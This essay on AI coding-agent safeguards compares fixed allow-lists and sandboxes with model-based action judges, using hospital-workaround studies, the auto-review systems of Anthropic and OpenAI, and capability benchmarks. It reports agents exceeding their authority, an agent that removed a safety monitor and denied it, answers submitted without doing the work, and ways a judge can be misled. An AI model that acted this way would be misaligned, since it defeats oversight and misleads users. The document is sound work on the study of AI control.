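Everything the critics fear happened in this case. The list blocked a legitimate request, and the doctor used the nearest available workaround, which was more dangerous and invisible. But one case can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't establish what the remedy should have been, since a more complete list or a quick way to request an exception might have protected the patient equally well.

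Researchers have counted workarounds to another hospital safeguard, the barcode scanner. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the system checks that the patient, drug, dose and time are right. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 types of workaround, with 31 types of cause, found in a study of five hospitals. The causes included torn labels, failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs or on rings on their belts. When a nurse scanned a copy, the system confirmed the patient's identity although nobody had checked the patient.

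In one month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of more than 300,000 doses. A later study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found that 66% of doses involved a workaround. Different hospitals and definitions may explain part of the gap. But the 10.3% counts only the overrides that nurses entered into the system, so it would miss workarounds such as scanning a copied barcode, which would look like any other scan.

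Van der Veen and colleagues also found that workarounds were associated with medication errors. This supports the critics, though an overstretched ward might produce more of both. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. This fits the compliance budget, since nurses with less time find the same check harder to put up with.

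Apart from the formulary case, these studies are about passwords, access rights and identity checks, not lists of permitted programs. They show that conscientious people regularly get around rules that obstruct their work, but not how much of this a well-kept allow-list would provoke.

### From employees to agents

The compliance budget is a theory about people whose patience runs out. A language model doesn't get fed up with logging in, and the tenth denial of the day affects it about as much as the first. There is also no obvious reason why a badly designed rule should make it lose respect for security in general, as it did with the employees Adams and Sasse interviewed. If annoyance were the only cause of workarounds, agents wouldn't use them.

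Agents' tirelessness is also a disadvantage, because the effort of finding a way around a rule gives some protection against people doing so. A nurse with six patients will settle for the first workaround that does the job, and the employees in Sasse's examples sometimes gave up the task. Agents have a goal and can search, which is all they need to find the nearest unblocked strategy. They can try a dozen alternatives in the time it takes a person to find the right form.

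Agents may also know less than people about why a rule exists. The employee with the memory stick deleted the files because they understood that losing them would be harmful. This precaution was inadequate, but it addressed the right danger. An agent that gets a rejection message with no explanation may have to guess whether the action was dangerous or somebody just forgot to list it. A good explanation would help, and so would training the agent to ask.

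Defenders of strict lists can point out that a list is easier to enforce on an agent than many workplace rules are on employees. Many of the rules that employees broke were only instructions, such as not to write passwords down, and people could break them with pen and paper or a colleague's login. An agent can act only through the tools that the harness provides. Kirlappos and colleagues concede that "hard" technical controls may prevent shadow security from developing, but they object that such controls cause resentment and turn users further against the security department. That objection is serious when the users are people, but it has much less force against a control on an agent.

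It should also be easier to see what an agent is doing. Nurses in the hospitals that Koppel and Smith's team studied kept private notes on paper, which no computer system recorded, whereas each of an agent's tool calls passes through the harness and can be logged. But logs have limits, as the copied barcodes show. If the agent reaches a blocked result through permitted calls, each entry may look normal, and somebody has to read several together to understand what happened.

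The workplace studies therefore can't settle how agents respond to restrictions. Agents lack the motive that best explains human evasion, but they can search for alternatives with much less effort. Only experiments on agents can show which difference matters more.

### The people who run the agents

The studies apply much more directly to the people who run agents. An operator has to answer the agent's requests, add missing entries to the list and restart jobs that stopped overnight. These tasks draw on the operator's compliance budget, and unlike the nurses and office workers, the operator can usually switch the restriction off.

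Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, expect operators to turn off strict restrictions. They describe an agent that copies a configuration file containing a secret key into a new project and then publishes the project at the user's request. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak the key. They observed that this can happen with one of Anthropic's smaller models. A fixed policy could prevent the leak only through a blanket restriction, such as a sandbox with no network access, and they say that "users are sure to disable" such restrictions quickly to meet their needs. They give no figures for this prediction, and it supports their case for the more flexible system they propose. It is still believable, given how employees treated less burdensome rules and given that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

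Switching off an agent's restrictions can do more damage than evading a password rule. Writing down a password exposes one account, whereas disabling the sandbox removes a safeguard against model mistakes, bad user instructions and outside attacks. Less drastically, the operator might add a very broad entry to stop the interruptions, or approve every request without reading it. Both responses leave the allow-list in place but weaken its protection.

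A company can stop operators from turning off the allow-list by managing the settings centrally. Operators are then in much the same position as the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed, with work to finish and an access request waiting for someone else's approval. Some will wait, and others may run the job on a personal machine or with a tool the company doesn't know about. Herley's reasoning explains why, since waiting loses the operator an afternoon, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on the company and its customers.

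### The defenders' reply

Defenders of allow-lists can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that it counts only against badly fitted rules. The researchers' recommendations support this argument, since none of them proposes doing without restrictions. Adams and Sasse suggest shared passwords for team information and individual passwords for individual work. Kirlappos and colleagues want companies to use workarounds as a guide to which rules need changing, and to involve employees in designing the replacements. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommend making protection easy to use correctly, a principle they call psychological acceptability.

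Some restrictions also work without provoking anyone. In the interviews at the multinational, 19 employees said they had behaved securely because a measure fitted in with other procedures or took almost no effort. One described a new wing with no fixed desks, where people couldn't leave documents lying around because they wouldn't know where they would be sitting the next day. That restriction is quite strict, but employees would gain nothing by getting around it.

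Britain's official password guidance changed in this direction in 2015. According to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, research by Sasse's group had suggested allowing ten login attempts instead of three, and the guidance drew on that work. The head of the government's cyber security centre later called the old advice unworkable. He cited Sasse's calculation that following it was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month. The new guidance kept passwords and made them easier to live with. (The university wrote this account to demonstrate the influence of its research. It reports how many people read the guidance, not whether they suffered fewer break-ins.)

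A hospital can similarly print tougher barcode labels and replace scanner batteries without giving up the check. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, found that scanning made work more accurate and consistent, but that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical routines could easily undermine these benefits.

The reply is convincing where the work is stable, but weaker where the work keeps changing, because somebody then has to keep updating the list. Koppel, Smith and colleagues say of managing permissions, "On paper, it's easy; in reality, it's not". Trainee doctors move to a different service every 30 days, so a hospital that limits access to one service has to reset each trainee's permissions every month. Even then, a colleague may consult a trainee about a former patient whose records the trainee can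 no longer open. An infectious disease specialist may sit on the committee that reviews medication errors, and so also need access to the pharmacy's and nurses' systems. A general-purpose agent may change roles like this several times in an hour.

A list that sometimes fits badly is less dangerous if exceptions are quick and leave a record. The barcode systems required nurses to give a reason for each override, and Koppel, Wetterneck and their team used those reasons to find out what was going wrong. An agent could explain its exceptions better than a nurse, since it can describe the blocked action in full and request an exception within seconds. But unless the company automates the decision, the request goes to a person who may already have received many others that day.

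## The case for judging each action instead of listing what is permitted

An allow-list sets what an agent may do before anyone knows the purpose of each action. Some developers think this is too early, because the same action can be routine or damaging depending on its purpose and circumstances. Sending code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files, is routine if the repository belongs to the user's team but a leak if it is public. The list's author can handle that case by listing the team's repositories, but other cases depend on what the user meant, which a list written in advance can't record.

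In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude looked up the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic reports another internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. Someone might have good reason to delete those branches or assign that role at another time, but here both actions were wrong because they went beyond the request. A person, a separate model or the agent itself therefore has to compare each action with the request when the action comes up.

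### Judgment by people

Claude Code originally relied on users to judge its requests, and they approved about 93% of them. Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. The company attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as requests multiply.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that human reviewers are tired, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

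In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

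Attention does fall, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so developers whose own work was at risk would probably do better.

Users need knowledge as well as attention to judge a request. Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason people approve commands they don't understand. The request shows the text of a command, and the user has to work out what it will change, who else depends on that, and whether anyone can undo it, which most office workers can't do.

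People push back more when the question is closer to their own goals. Anthropic finds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users must have rejected some safe plans because they wanted something else. Even so, it seems more sensible to ask people what they want done than to ask them to check each command.

Users who tire of permission requests often write their own, very loose allow-lists. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to an automatic judge is almost no checking.

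### Judgment by a second model

Anthropic built auto mode for these users. The harness first applies the user's rules and allows a built-in list of read-only tools, such as file reading and search. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the judge. Next, it allows edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review later. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

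Anthropic describes the judge as a separate model that works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the check flags the action, the model reasons step by step in the second stage. It compares the action with more than twenty default rules on what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Anything the agent decides to do on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a repair.

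Anthropic measured two kinds of error: harmless actions that the judge blocked and dangerous ones that it allowed. An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions passed (52 real cases) | Data leaks passed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
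| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the judge then passes more than twice as many overeager actions. Accepting this could still be safer, because a judge catches nothing if people switch it off to avoid false alarms. OpenAI observes in an account of its automatic code reviewer that people will bypass a check that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

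Anthropic's statement that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions is based on this 17% miss rate. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In all 52, either an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. Overeager actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a model to spot too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but misread what the user had consented to. For instance, when a user asked for some tidying up, the judge took the request to cover a drastic step that the user hadn't mentioned. A list can't be used to determine what a request covers, and the judge gets this wrong fairly often.

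Auto mode did better in later tests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked it with synthetic cases. Auto mode missed 12% of these at first and 7% after repairs. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

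OpenAI's comparable feature for Codex is Auto-review, which reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits and only the reviewer changes. The reviewer is a Codex agent with the narrower job of deciding whether one action should run. OpenAI says it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

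Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

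In tests on synthetic cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions. The rate for attacker-prompted actions fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they thought many of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. Comparing the 90.3% with Anthropic's 83% is not a fair way to rank the two companies' products, because OpenAI wrote its cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

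In one evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company called Trajectory Labs tested both products against the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no judge at all, so the judge had very few successful attacks to prevent. Without its reviewer, the OpenAI model had a 19.03% attack success rate, so Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards.

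### Judgment by the agent itself

A separate judge sees an action only after the agent has proposed it. Developers also want the agent itself to choose well, and both companies publish documents that describe how it should choose.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need sound judgment for cases their instructions don't cover, but must stay true to what people want and accept their oversight. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

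According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision adds that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The model should follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and check with the user when it suspects they would reconsider a request. It should also support correction and shutdown. If it believes the user is making a mistake, it should warn them and let them decide.

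Another rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Without this rule, an agent that believes it is being tested might treat a restriction as part of the puzzle. Mowshowitz regrets a different change, which lets users override the instruction to control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases.

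Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic reasons that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action.

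A permission check is a form of oversight, so the two documents lead to much the same answer for an agent that has just been denied permission. The agent may use its judgment to do less than its permissions allow or to ask for more permissions, but not to take them itself. Its judgment therefore supplements outside limits, which offers little support for removing those limits.

Neither document guarantees the conduct it describes. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

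The main agent also has a conflict of interest. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises it to complete the user's task, which creates pressure "to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". A separate reviewer with no task to finish is under less of that pressure. Trębacz and colleagues would eventually like to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, but they don't think today's agents are ready.

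### What a fallible judge costs

Defenders of strict lists object that a judge with a small error rate will still make many errors if it judges enough actions. Suppose a company's agents submit 100,000 actions a day to a judge, and 100 of them are overeager. At Anthropic's published rates, the judge would stop 83 of those and pass 17. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions.

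Seventeen unauthorised actions a day is a lot if one of them could delete a customer database. The 400 false alarms mean that about five denials in six would block harmless actions, so an agent that guessed a given denial was a mistake would usually be right. The developer still needs the agent to respect every denial.

Anthropic replies that a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. It says a judge with a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched all checks off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people read that carefully. But the comparison is with approval by a person, and a network rule that simply blocks the transfer has no such miss rate.

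The agent may also persuade the judge to approve an unsafe action. A model trying to finish a task can produce plausible reasons why its next step is safe, so Anthropic shows the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, the judge did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic showed the judge only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

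Withholding information from the judge makes some actions harder to assess. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI shows its reviewer more, including tool results and the agent's updates to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees, and they warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

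Judging also takes time and computing power. Both companies limit this by sending the judge only part of the work, and Anthropic's quick check handles most of that part. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the judge's extra computation. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that choose such a feature may have been moving faster anyway. The judge probably costs much less than the time people would spend answering the agent's questions.

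The loss of predictability is harder to make up for. An administrator can read a list and know what the harness will refuse, but nobody can reliably predict the decisions of a judge whose answer depends on the whole conversation. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and accept it in exchange for a policy that can take account of circumstances.

### A boundary with judgment inside it

Most of these objections apply to a judge that works alone, which neither company recommends. Codex starts with a sandbox and uses the reviewer for exceptions. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises customers to "fix the boundary first" by adding narrow permissions for routine work, rather than training the reviewer to approve those actions. A well-chosen list leaves the judge fewer decisions to get wrong.

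Claude Code similarly lets users combine an allow-list with case-by-case judgment. Anthropic says that with the sandbox on, shell commands still go through the normal permission checks unless the user chooses otherwise. When a command tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, the permission mode determines what happens next, and a person or a model considers the request.

Auto mode now also has some fixed prohibitions. For example, Anthropic designed the judge never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions. That person has far fewer requests to answer, and so has a better chance of reading them properly.

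Combining a boundary with a judge still leaves some actions unchecked. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and auto mode allows edits in the project folder without review. An agent can do real damage there, for instance by overwriting work the user hadn't saved elsewhere, so users depend on the agent's own judgment and on being able to undo its changes.

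## How much capability a fixed allow-list costs

Anyone who puts a boundary around an agent, with or without a judge inside it, needs to know how much work the boundary will prevent. Most benchmarks for coding agents can't measure this, because they let the agent do anything inside a disposable computer. Studies of protective systems such as CaMeL, Progent and the Verifier Tax measured lost work, but each under a single set of restrictions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents the same tasks under three increasingly strict policies. They work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiments.

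### Twelve agents, 89 tasks and three policies

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks include compiling a program, setting up a web server and training a small model, and automatic tests check the results. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, an add-on that runs these tasks under restrictions enforced by the operating system. They tested twelve models, each paired with one harness: Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in Terminus-2. Every pair attempted every task three times under each policy.

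| Policy | Administrator rights | Files the agent may change | Network addresses it may reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | yes | all | all |
| Ordinary user | no | any that an ordinary user may change | all |
| Strictest | no, with further limits on privileges | the working, temporary and harness folders | 205 listed domains |

Even the strictest policy lets agents read files anywhere and connect to GitHub, the main sites for software packages and several large cloud services. Its network list comes largely from the default list for Claude Code on the web, whereas Claude Code's local sandbox starts with an empty list. But the researchers added no domains to suit the tasks. The benchmark's own solutions to 36 of the tasks download from a total of 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list.

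Nobody told the agents about the policy. When it blocked an action, the agent saw an ordinary error, such as a refused connection or a read-only folder.

Davidovich and colleagues use two measures. SR is the success rate, the percentage of attempts that pass the tests, and C is the mean cost per task in model fees. For each pair they compare a policy with the open one:

- change in success = SR(policy) − SR(open), in percentage points
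- change in cost = 100 × (C(policy) − C(open)) / C(open), in percent

The second measure is relative because the pairs' prices differ so much. One pass through all 89 tasks without restrictions cost $13.28 with the cheapest pair and $316.44 with the most expensive.

### What the agents lost

All twelve pairs solved fewer tasks under the strictest policy and cost more to run. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 points, and cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The table shows four of the pairs. Prices are for one pass through the 89 tasks, and the last column is that price divided by the number of tasks solved.

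| Model and harness | Solved, open → strictest | Cost of one pass | Cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |

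With no restrictions, Grok 4.5 solved 82.0% of 89 tasks (about 73) for $46.20, or about $0.63 per solved task. Under the strictest policy, it solved 74.9% (about 67) for $123.49, or about $1.85 per solved task, nearly three times as much. Its success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points, the smallest drop of the twelve, but its total cost rose by 167.3%, the largest increase.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the models, did the opposite. Its bill rose by only 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 percentage points, from about 64 tasks to about 48, so each solved task cost about 50% more. Luna still cost roughly a sixth as much as Grok per solved task, but the lower price is of little use to a company that needs one of the 16 or so tasks Luna no longer solved.

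Someone choosing a model for a restricted workplace on success alone would pick Grok, but GPT-5.6 Sol was less than a point behind it under the strictest policy and cost less than half as much.

The loss in capability also depends on the harness. Davidovich and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 lost 13.9 points under the strictest policy when run in Codex, compared with 7.1 in Grok Build. Luna in Grok Build fell from an already low 34.5% of tasks solved to 25.5% under the strictest policy. Its bill fell too, so a smaller bill can just mean that an agent got less done. These results therefore describe pairs of model and harness, not fixed properties of a model.

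Small gaps between pairs mean little, because agents' results vary from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran coding agents with nothing changed and found that typically 13% of tasks in a hard set switched between pass and fail. Three attempts per task reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. But all twelve pairs got worse on both measures, which noise alone is very unlikely to cause.

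### Tasks blocked by design

A task is blocked by design if the policy forbids something the task requires. To find these tasks, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy, and 50 of the 89 still worked. They then tried to write new solutions that complied with the policy for the other 39 tasks. They succeeded for 32, leaving seven for which they found no compliant solution.

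Six of the seven require the agent to put software or settings in system folders, which the policy makes read-only. The seventh needs a particular file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the network list, and no listed site has a copy.

It is debatable whether these failures count as lost capability. A company that makes its system folders read-only wants to stop agents from changing them, so in six cases the policy worked as intended. In some of those cases, a small change to the request, such as asking for a working program without specifying its folder, would probably have made the task possible. The Hugging Face file looks more like a gap in the list, which an administrator could fix in a minute if asked.

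All seven tasks count as failures in the headline figures. Across the twelve pairs, success fell by an average of about 14 points on all 89 tasks, but by less than 9 when those seven are excluded. Some of the remaining loss came from faulty tests, which checked for a program only where the agent could no longer put it. On one task, no attempt under the strictest policy passed the original test, but 80.6% passed after the researchers corrected the test. With the corrected tests, the average loss on the other 82 tasks was 7.4 points.

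The seven impossible tasks also distort the cost figures, most of all for Grok. Subtracting Grok's bill for the other 82 tasks from its total shows that the seven cost $1.28 with no restrictions and $47.85 under the strictest policy, where it passed almost none of them. Grok's costs rose by 167% across all 89 tasks, but by 68% on the 82 solvable ones. Luna's bill for the seven rose only from $0.74 to $1.78.

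An agent that recognised and reported impossible tasks, or an operator who removed them beforehand, would have saved most of Grok's $47.85. On the solvable tasks, across all twelve pairs, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points and cost rose by about 5% to 68%. These figures are better estimates of a restriction's effect on a company that doesn't give its agents impossible tasks.

### Slow failures and wrong answers

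On the 82 solvable tasks, agents seldom gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failures by when each attempt ended.

| Outcome, % of attempts | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong answer | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Timeouts made up about 59% of the extra failures and wrong answers about 37%. The four models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the additional timeouts, while the extra failures of the Codex pairs were almost always answers that were finished in time but failed the tests. A longer time limit might turn some of the timeouts into successes, at a higher price.

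Wrong answers are the more worrying failure because someone may rely on them. One task asked for a statistical analysis using a specialised package. Agents under the strictest policy nearly always got the numbers right, but each left the package where only its own program could find it. Two of the tests opened a fresh session, as a colleague would, and failed every time. Without restrictions, 88.9% of attempts at this task passed.

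However, the wrong-answer category includes more than faulty results. The researchers counted a failed attempt as stopping early only if it was among the shortest tenth of attempts at that task, and they counted any other failure within the time limit as a wrong answer. An agent that tried for a while and then honestly reported that it couldn't finish would fall into this category too. The agents also had no one to ask for permission, which is often the right response to a denial in a real product. So the table shows that agents kept working, but not how candid they were when they failed.

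The losses were concentrated in the 32 tasks whose standard solution the policy had broken. On these, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Costs rose to an average of 2.59 times the original on the 32 tasks and 1.14 times on the 50. The two groups had been about equally hard before the restrictions, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

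Anyone writing an allow-list can therefore estimate much of the loss in capability before running an agent. A company could replay the steps of completed jobs under the proposed policy and see which steps fail. The trial period that the NIST guide recommends for office computers serves the same purpose.

### Building another route

To find out where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues had Luna attempt two tasks, each 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times under the strictest policy. One task was to build a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. The other was to train an image classifier with an old software package. The typical cost of an attempt roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones. The success rate stayed at about 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task.

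The researchers read all 200 restricted attempts and attributed 97% of the added cost to agents building workarounds. An agent that couldn't install software in the usual way would build the tools it needed from source code, or find substitute data, and then continue the task.

When the agents went round a block, as critics of strict lists predict, they mostly used routes the policy permitted. The operating system enforced the policy throughout, and the researchers checked before each attempt that every restriction was working. An agent that fetched a package from a listed site, or built it in a folder it was allowed to change, stayed inside the policy. The researchers' own solutions to the 32 broken tasks use similar permitted routes.

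The agents also had no way of knowing that a rule was involved. A refused connection can mean that an administrator has blocked a site or that the site is down, and a competent programmer would try another source if a site were down. An experiment on circumvention has to make the prohibition clear to the agent and then see whether it tries to get the prohibited result anyway. This experiment did neither, so it can't show whether agents defy or respect rules.

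The word "most" is needed because nobody checked each reroute against the purpose of the rule that prompted it. These rules had no recorded purpose beyond generally hardening the machine. If a company keeps approved copies of software so that it can vet them, an agent that builds its own copy from source may bypass the vetting without contacting a blocked address.

The task that needed the Hugging Face file asks for a count of the words and word fragments in a dataset. In 13 attempts, the agent submitted exactly the right number without ever obtaining the dataset, and the test accepted it. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the answer, though they can't tell. No data got past the network rule, but a user who received the number would have had no reason to suspect that the agent hadn't counted anything.

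Agents also wasted effort on blocked actions. About a third of the attempts with complete records included at least one denial. Attempts that hit the network allow-list averaged 10.5 network denials each, with a maximum of 171. Many of these probably came from ordinary installation programs, which retry failed downloads automatically, rather than from the model's decisions. Agents never repeated an action after an error that looked final, such as a read-only folder. This suggests that a clear refusal would save money, as would telling the model about the sandbox at the start of a session, as Codex does, but the study didn't test either.

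### How much of the loss comes from the list

The strictest policy changes the network, the files and the agent's privileges together, so we can't tell from its results how much the allow-list alone lowers success. The middle policy, which removes administrator rights but leaves the network open, helps a little in separating these effects. Averaged over the twelve pairs and all 89 tasks, success was 73.7% with no restrictions, 61.4% under the middle policy and 59.4% under the strictest, so most of the drop had already occurred under the middle policy. Four pairs scored slightly higher under the strictest policy than under the middle one, presumably by chance.

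The two-point drop is only the effect of adding the network list to the earlier restrictions. If an agent already fails a task because it can't install a program, closing the network as well doesn't change the result. The network list might have accounted for a good deal more if the researchers had introduced it first.

Of the 32 broken solutions, the network list alone broke six and contributed to the failure of another eleven. Limits on files and privileges broke the other fifteen. The network list alone made only one task in the benchmark impossible, because listed sites offered an equivalent for every other blocked download. The list had 205 domains, which gave a resourceful agent many alternatives, and a shorter list would offer fewer.

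Costs followed a different pattern from success. For ten of the twelve pairs, the cost rose again between the middle policy and the strictest one, and Grok's rose from $81.59 to $123.49. Network denials were also much more common than any other kind. One plausible explanation is that the network list made agents search for longer but seldom stopped them permanently. Testing this properly would require a run with only the network list, which Davidovich and colleagues did not do.

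### A second measurement, which includes attacks

Davidovich and colleagues also don't report whether the restrictions made anyone safer. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured both capability losses and protection. Most of them worked at Microsoft, and they were testing their own system against ordinary sandboxes, so they had some interest in showing that fixed lists reduce capability.

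They used one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in a harness they had built. It made three attempts at each of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and each of 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar. The standard sandbox allowed writing only in the working and temporary folders, apart from a few protected files, and limited network access to Claude Code's default list. The strict sandbox allowed no writing and limited network access to sites that distribute software packages. In the runs below, nobody was available to approve exceptions.

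| Sandbox | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything allowed | 77.9% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard | 64.8% | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0% |

The standard sandbox comes closer than Boundary-Bench to testing an allow-list by itself, because it differed from the open setting only in which files the agent could change and which addresses it could reach. The model scored 13.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench in the sandbox than in the open setting. An older model in the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 9.7 points under the strictest policy of Boundary-Bench. The harnesses and policies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the restrictions clearly had more than a trivial effect on the newer model's score.

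Kim and colleagues traced the standard sandbox's failures on the office tasks mainly to its blocking network addresses that the work needed. For example, it never completed the weekly planning task. Their own system completed it every time, because it could allow harmless connections that the list had left out.

The strict sandbox's result was only 2.2% mostly because the tasks consisted of writing files and the agent wasn't allowed to write any. The agent did much better on the office tasks, even though they all involve writing files too, presumably because it could use other tools outside the sandboxed shell.

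The attack column shows the worst case, because the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model did once malicious text reached it. Models resist many such attacks, so real rates would be lower, but this method tests the sandbox separately from the model's ability to resist. On the office tasks, the standard sandbox reduced completed work by 17.6 points and cut successful attacks from all 39 to 3. The strict sandbox reduced completed work by another 29.4 points to stop those three, which were all repetitions of a single attack. Unless that attack would have been disastrous, the strict sandbox doesn't seem worth the additional lost work, and adding one more protected file to the standard sandbox might have stopped the attack too.

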